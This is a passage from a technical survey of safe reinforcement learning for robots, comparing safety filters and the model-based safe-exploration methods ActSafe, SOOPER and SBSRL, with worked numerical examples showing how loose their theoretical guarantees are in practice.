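Some related filters replace the simulation during operation with a learned value. *MAGICS* (2024) trains both players with a different algorithm and uses the resulting critic as the filter. In a hardware test, a Go2 withstood pulls peaking above 120 newtons over 25 seconds. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the algorithm converges to a local minimax solution, where neither player can improve by small changes. This convergence result concerns training and does not bound the critic's error in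 any particular state.

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a learned critic as a barrier function, so that the filter intervenes gradually. With this filter, a simulated Go2 robot stayed safe in all 50 trials while a trained opponent attacked it. It stayed safe in 38% of trials with a filter that intervened only at the last moment, and in 16% without a filter. Having no failures in 50 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

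For some tasks, reaching the target is itself dangerous. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) has the Go2 jump across a 25-centimetre gap, in simulation and on the real robot. A filter that only had to get the robot across often succeeded, but the robot was prone to falling on landing or shortly afterwards. The paper's own filter also requires the robot to remain safe after landing, and had a significantly higher success rate.

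*Shield-Loco* (2026) filters footsteps instead of motor commands. Three times a second, it looks five steps ahead (about 150 physics simulator steps) and changes planned footholds that would make a Go2 robot step on objects such as phones or cables. Its tests, in simulation and on a real robot, count planned and actual contacts separately because the robot can still touch an object while carrying out a plan that avoids them all.

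## Exploring with learned models and calibrated uncertainty

PS2-RL can simulate its backup policy accurately because the designers already know the dynamics. An agent that has to learn the dynamics can simulate accurately only where it has enough data, so it also needs to estimate how reliable each prediction is.

A learned model does not make exploration safe by itself. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) trained simulated robots partly on data from a learned model. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer training samples than model-free methods, but the constraints held only approximately. Later methods also use the model's error bars to decide which policies the agent may run.

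### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

After $n$ episodes, the agent has a nominal model $\mu_n$ with error bars $\pm\beta\sigma_n$, as in the Gaussian process methods described earlier. $\mathcal{F}_n$ is the set of models that stay within these error bars. Under each model $f$ in this set, a policy $\pi$ has an expected reward $J_r(\pi, f)$ and an expected cost $J_c(\pi, f)$.

Without constraints, a good strategy is to judge each policy by the most favourable plausible model. Suppose the plausible models predict that one policy will earn between 8 and 10, and another between 3 and 15. An agent using this optimistic strategy runs the second. If it earns 15, the agent has found the better policy. If it earns 3, the new data rule out the models that predicted more, and the agent soon stops choosing it.

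This reasoning fails for costs. Suppose the second policy's expected cost is somewhere between 5 and 40, and the budget is 25. The agent could find out by running the policy, but if the answer is 40 it has already broken the constraint. It therefore judges cost by the least favourable plausible model:

$$\max_\pi \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_r(\pi, f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d.$$

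The policies that satisfy this condition form the safe set. In earlier sections safe sets contained states, but here they contain policies.

### Why the safe set has to grow

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between three routes. Routes A and B are known to be safe and have rewards of 10 and 4. Route C has a reward of 20, but it crosses a smooth floor on which some plausible models predict too many collisions. Route B includes a short stretch of the same floor, so driving it would show how well the wheels grip.

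No plausible model gives B a reward above 4, so a robot that is optimistic only about reward takes A in every episode and never learns that C is safe. Five trips along B would lose it 30 units of reward, but if they proved C safe, the robot would make up the loss in three more trips. A safe explorer therefore sometimes needs data from places where it expects little reward, because those data can add policies to the safe set.

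ActSafe, the method that As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ACTSAFE*, does this in a separate first stage. For a fixed number of episodes the agent ignores the task and runs the safe policy that promises to visit the most uncertain states and actions:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_n}\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t, a_t)\|\Big],$$

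where $\mathcal{S}_n$ is the safe set and $T$ the length of an episode. In the second stage, the agent maximises reward within the enlarged set.

A new policy enters the safe set if it is close enough to a policy already in it. The old policy's worst-case cost plus a bound on the difference between the two must stay within the budget. If the two policies' actions always differ by $\Delta a$, and $\Delta a$ is small, this bound is

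$$D = T\Big(L_c\,\Delta a + T\,C_{\max}\,\frac{L_f\,\Delta a}{\sigma_w}\Big).$$

$L_c$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the random disturbances. The second term accounts for the chance that a different action leads to a different next state, from which the rest of the episode could incur high cost.

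For an episode of 100 steps with $C_{\max} = L_c = 1$, $L_f = 1.2$ and $\sigma_w = 0.1$, the bound is about $120{,}000\,\Delta a$. If the old policy leaves 10 units of the budget unused, the new policy's actions may differ from the old ones by at most 0.00008. For a motor command that ranges from −1 to 1, this means the set grows in extremely small steps.

As and colleagues assume that the designers can name some safe policies in advance, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the dynamics have bounded complexity relative to a kernel. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent stays within the budget throughout learning and finds a near-optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. They believe they were the first to prove both for model-based learning with continuous states and actions. Their practical version works from images and can build on Dreamer, an existing method for learning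 models. On standard benchmarks, it had significantly fewer violations than other methods but did not eliminate them.

Wendl and colleagues stress that, until the separate first stage ends, the agent works on a goal unrelated to its task and its reward can be arbitrarily poor.

### SOOPER's switching rule

SOOPER, a method by Wendl and colleagues, starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$ that is cautious but already does the task to some extent. Designers can train this policy in a simulator or on recorded data. It must meet the budget under every model in $\mathcal{F}_0$, the set of models that seem plausible before the agent has acted.

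In the real environment the learned policy proposes an action, and SOOPER estimates what would happen if the agent took this action and then handed control to the prior. Finding the worst model in $\mathcal{F}_n$ for every such test would take far too much computation. SOOPER simulates only the nominal model and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big], \qquad s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a.$$

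If $\lambda$ is large enough, this estimate is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model. The learned policy may act at step $t$ only if

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{cost so far}} + \ \gamma^t\, Q_n(s_t,a_t) \ <\ d.$$

Otherwise the prior takes over, and in the proof it keeps control for the rest of the episode.

For example, an agent with a budget of 25 and a discount of 0.99 might have accumulated a cost of 8 by step 50, when $\gamma^{50} \approx 0.605$. If the estimate $Q_n$ for the proposed action is 20, the total is $8 + 0.605 \times 20 \approx 20.1$, which is within the budget, so the learned policy may act. If the estimate is 30, the total is about 26.2, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over.

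The safety proof is by induction, much like the one for a stored MPC plan. At the start, handing over to the prior is assumed to stay within the budget. Each action that passes the test leaves enough of the budget to hand over afterwards, on average over the random disturbances. So if an action fails the test, the agent can hand over to the prior instead and still stay within the budget on average.

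Because the rule counts the cost actually incurred, the agent can enter situations that the prior would avoid, as long as handing over to the prior would still keep the total cost within the limit. It can therefore collect data that the prior alone would never provide.

### Training in a problem that ends early

The learned policy trains inside the model, where accidents do no harm. Wendl and colleagues end a simulated episode as soon as the switching rule would call the prior policy. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's return from that state.

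Suppose the race car could earn 80 on a fast line close to the obstacles and 50 on a slightly wider line, while the prior would earn 30. In an ordinary simulation, the agent would learn the fast line. On the real track, the switching rule would interrupt the agent at once, and the car would earn about 30. In the modified problem, the fast line also earns only 30 during training, so the agent learns the wider line. The earlier theorem on safety filters relied on the same principle, that an agent should train on the consequences of its corrections.

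The modified problem has no explicit constraint, so any standard algorithm can solve it. To encourage exploration and enlarge the safe set, the objective adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,\big(\tilde r_t + w\,u_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $\tilde r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of the modified problem, $u_t$ is the size of the uncertainty $\sigma_n$ at that step, and the weight $w$ is the sum of an exploration term and a term for enlarging the safe set. The agent therefore seeks out uncertainty during planning, while the same uncertainty makes the switching rule stricter during operation. With a large enough bonus, the delivery robot would prefer route B to A until it knew how well its wheels grip.

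SAILR, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng proposed in 2021, also ends training episodes when a backup policy intervenes. According to Wendl and colleagues, its designers have to choose the final reward by hand. SAILR guarantees a near-optimal final policy only if interventions become rare, and no formal conditions ensure that they do.

### The two theorems

Both theorems about SOOPER rest on these assumptions:

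- The random disturbances are independent and normally distributed.
- The designers know Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward and the cost.
- The dynamics have bounded complexity relative to a kernel, and the designers know the bound.
- With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics lie inside the error bars in every episode.
- The prior policy meets the budget under every model in $\mathcal{F}_0$.

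The first theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The second concerns regret, the total reward that the agent loses over $N$ episodes compared with the best policy within the budget. If that best policy stays strictly below the budget, then with the same probability

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi_n)\big) \ \le\ O\big(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\big),$$

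where $\bar\pi_n$ is the learned policy combined with the switching rule, and $\Gamma$ is the information capacity that bounded exploration in earlier sections. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode goes to zero. Unlike a guarantee for the final policy alone, this limits how much reward the agent can sacrifice along the way.

To prove the bound, Wendl and colleagues split the loss into two parts. One comes from planning with an imperfect model, and the other from interventions that would interrupt even the best policy because the cost estimate is too pessimistic. Since the best policy is safe, these interventions stop as the error bars shrink. Both parts are therefore at most a multiple of the uncertainty that the agent encounters, and the agent reduces this uncertainty by seeking it out.

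The budget constrains expected cumulative cost, so individual states and even whole episodes can still be unsafe. Discounting also gives late costs little weight. Wendl and colleagues identify constraints that hold with high probability in particular states as an open problem. They note that MASE, an earlier method with such constraints, needs an emergency stop that works in any state.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

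Wendl and colleagues first tested transfer between different dynamics on five simulated tasks, including cart-pole swing-up, a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained the priors under altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength. The car's prior came from a model that ignores how the tyres interact with the ground. Every method then continued learning on the true dynamics, with five random seeds.

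SOOPER stayed within the cost budget in all five tasks. No other method that did so, including SAILR in some tasks, achieved clearly higher reward. The costs are averages over 128 test runs, which is the right measure for a limit on expected cost but does not show the cost of the worst run.

In another test, the cart-pole agent received only three consecutive grey 64×64-pixel images. An image encoder, trained beforehand under altered dynamics, compressed them into a short list of numbers, and SOOPER learned a model of how these numbers change. It met the constraint and came close to the best performance. Its error bars apply to the compressed images, so they cannot reflect a danger that the encoder leaves out.

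The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that receives 60 commands per second and must reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the motors and motion-capture system made control harder. The prior came from a physics simulator. Over five seeds, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the prior's reward and met the constraint throughout learning. In a second version, with a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, it also improved while meeting the constraint.

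In tests of SOOPER's components, costs stayed high on the cart-pole and the simulated car when simulated episodes did not end at an intervention. With early endings, the prior had to intervene less and less often. A good prior shortens learning as well as making it safer. In a navigation task, the researchers halved the goal's radius from 0.3 to 0.15 after training the prior. SOOPER adapted to the smaller goal faster than an agent with a hand-written braking policy as its backup, although braking was also safe. Agents that learned from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

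SOOPER also tolerated disturbances that the theorems do not cover. Random errors of up to 0.25 in every motor command, on a scale from −1 to 1, caused no violations in any of the five tasks. The priors were trained without these errors but were conservative enough to prevent violations despite them.

### Testing a policy on many sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the worst-case model with a finite set of sampled models. Its method, SBSRL, draws $M$ complete models from a Gaussian process before learning starts. After each episode, it clips every sample to the current error bars. A policy may run only if its expected cost is at most $d - \Delta_\zeta$ under every sample.

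The safety proof needs just one sample that differs from the true dynamics by at most $\zeta$ everywhere. Clipping cannot move that sample further from the truth as long as the error bars are right. The margin

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\sqrt{p}\ \frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

with $p$ as the state dimension, covers the remaining difference. A policy that is safe for the nearby sample, with this margin, is therefore safe for the real system. Nobody needs to know which sample it is, because the policy has to pass on all of them.

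SBSRL also replaces the exploration bonus with a minimum amount of uncertainty that each policy must collect, measured along its path in the nominal model. It maximises reward among the policies that meet this minimum. A bonus would need a weight, and for the delivery robot a weight that is too small would leave it on route A, while one that is too large would send it along uninformative detours. Under SBSRL, the agent runs the most rewarding policy if that policy is already informative enough. Exploration ends when no safe policy meets the minimum, at which point the model is accurate along the paths of all safe policies.

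Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy meets the budget and exploration ends after a finite number of episodes. The final policy's reward is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable by policies that stay a certain distance from the budget and are continuously connected to the initial safe policies. Halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples the bound on the number of episodes.

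| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe start | A set of safe policies | One prior policy | A policy with room to spare under all initial models |
| Test of cost | Worst plausible model | Nominal model plus uncertainty penalty | Every sampled model |
| Exploration | Separate first stage | Bonus in the objective | Minimum uncertainty per episode |
| Performance guarantee | Near-optimal final policy | Limited loss over all episodes | Near-optimal final policy |

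In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode across five seeds. A version that checked only the average prediction violated the constraint in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached good performance sooner than ActSafe did with a first stage of three or five episodes.

A version with neural networks learned five larger tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot. It met the constraint throughout training in all 25 runs per task, and Vignola and colleagues report that it earned more reward than the safe baselines, including SOOPER. On the real race car, it ran for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. It earned more reward than its prior and stayed within a cost budget of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. The version that used only an average estimate had higher costs during training.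 Each policy drove only one episode before the next update, so the reported average over three runs only roughly measures a policy's expected cost.

Yarden As and Andreas Krause co-authored all three papers. Their methods share tasks and code structure, which makes the comparisons cleaner, but other groups have reason to repeat those comparisons. All three methods learn in episodes, and Vignola and colleagues note that on a real machine someone has to reset the system after each episode. The MPC method of Prajapat and colleagues avoids these resets.

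### How far the programs are from the theorems

SOOPER's safety theorem specifies how large the uncertainty penalty must be:

$$\lambda = \bar C\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \frac{(1+\sqrt{p})\,\beta}{\sigma_w}.$$

The factor $(1+\sqrt p)\beta$, multiplied by the uncertainty, bounds the error between a plausible prediction and the nominal one. Dividing by $\sigma_w$ compares this error with the random noise, because an error much smaller than the noise barely changes where the system is likely to end up. The remaining factors bound the cost that could result from ending up elsewhere, with $\bar C$ setting its scale.

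For a discount of 0.99, four state variables, $\beta = 2$, noise of 0.1 and a cost scale of 1, the penalty is

$$\lambda = 1 \times 99 \times \frac{3 \times 2}{0.1} = 5{,}940.$$

Suppose the prior incurs no cost and the uncertainty is the same everywhere along its path. The penalty then adds a total of 594,000 times this uncertainty to the cost estimate. With a budget of 25, the learned policy may act at the start of an episode only if the uncertainty is below about 0.00004. To become that precise, a Gaussian process would need about 23 million observations of the same state and action, or correspondingly many nearby. Until then, the prior would be in control from the first step. A system with less noise would need an even larger penalty coefficient, 59,400 if the noise were 0.01.

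Wendl and colleagues tune the penalty in their experiments. On the cart-pole, larger penalties made the agent meet the constraint more reliably but lowered its rewards. The experiments do not show that a tuned penalty bounds the true cost in a new task.

The theoretical exploration bonus is even less usable. The term in $w$ for enlarging the safe set contains the factor $(1+\lambda)^2\lambda$, which is about $2 \times 10^{11}$ in this example. An agent with this bonus would ignore its task until it had almost nothing left to learn. In the experiments, an intermediate bonus worked best, because a small one left the safe set too small and a large one wasted episodes on exploration.

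The regret bound describes what happens in the very long run. For the smooth kernel used in earlier examples and the cart-pole's five inputs, $\Gamma$ is of order $(\ln n)^6$, where $n$ is the number of observations. With all constants ignored, the bound falls below $N$, the loss of an agent that forgoes one unit of reward in every episode, only after about $10^{100}$ episodes. The theorem shows that the average loss eventually vanishes, but it doesn't explain the good results within a few hundred episodes, which are probably due to the quality of the priors and the smoothness of the tasks.

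SBSRL's theorem has a similar problem with the number of samples, which must satisfy

$$M \ \ge\ \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-p\,(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

$B$ bounds the complexity of the difference between the prior model and the truth, and $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. With $p = 4$, $B = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula requires about 13,700 samples even if that probability were 1. If it were 1%, the formula would require 1.4 trillion.

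$\zeta$ would have to be far below 1%. With episodes of 100 steps, noise of 0.1 and costs of at most 1 per step, the margin $\Delta_\zeta$ is $200{,}000\,\zeta$. If the safest initial policy leaves 10 units of the budget unused, $\zeta$ has to be below 0.00005. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large. They used 30 with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks.

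The theory requires following one sampled model through the whole episode, but their main experiments drew a new random prediction at every simulated step. When they instead followed samples fixed from the start, the agent again had no violations. A variant that drew new models after each episode had slight violations on the cart-pole. In all these tests, the planner subtracted a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget, so even the simulated constraints were soft.

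### Can ensembles supply the error bars?

Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, so the practical versions of SOOPER and SBSRL use ensembles of neural networks and replace $\sigma_n$ with the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. This makes larger systems feasible. The race car has 7 state variables and 2 actions, but SBSRL's networks took 45 inputs, including past measurements and commands, to cope with delays.

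Vignola and colleagues state that the theorems for Gaussian processes do not cover the ensemble version, because nothing guarantees that one of the networks is close to the true dynamics. Even in the ideal case, where the true dynamics are a sixth draw from the same distribution as the five networks, the true cost of a fixed policy would exceed all five sampled costs with a probability of one in six. With 30 samples, the probability would be one in 31. A safety margin reduces this risk, but training increases it, because the agent looks for policies that happen to do well on the available samples. On the cart-pole, five networks were enough to meet the constraint, and more networks widened the margin but slightly reduced the reward.

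Real ensembles do not meet these ideal conditions. The error bars of a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel widen with distance from its data, but the networks in an ensemble can all be wrong in the same way far from their data, as with UPSi. Vignola and colleagues write that networks trained from scratch are typically poorly calibrated at first, so they train their models on recorded data before the agent acts.

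Wendl and colleagues found that ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. Comparisons with versions that use only the ensemble's average prediction partly support this, since the networks' disagreement must carry some information about risk if using it prevents violations. But this evidence is indirect, because a cautious prior or a large penalty can also keep violations low when the uncertainty estimates are wrong.

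Designers can recalibrate a model by comparing its error bars with held-out data and widening them until they contain the intended share of outcomes. If 20% of the outcomes lie outside bars that should contain 95%, the designers widen the bars by increasing $\beta$. But the held-out data come from places already visited, so recalibration cannot confirm that the error bars are accurate in places the agent has yet to explore.

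Disagreement between networks is comparatively harmless, because the switching rule becomes stricter there and the exploration bonus leads the agent to collect data once it can do so safely. The worst errors occur where all the networks agree and are wrong. Neither the penalty nor the bonus has much effect there, so the agent has no reason to avoid or investigate the area. This could easily happen near obstacles. The recorded data for SBSRL's simulated tests came from a policy that may have been unsafe, so they could include accidents. The data for the real car came from a safe driver, whose 25,000 recorded steps probably contained few hard collisions.
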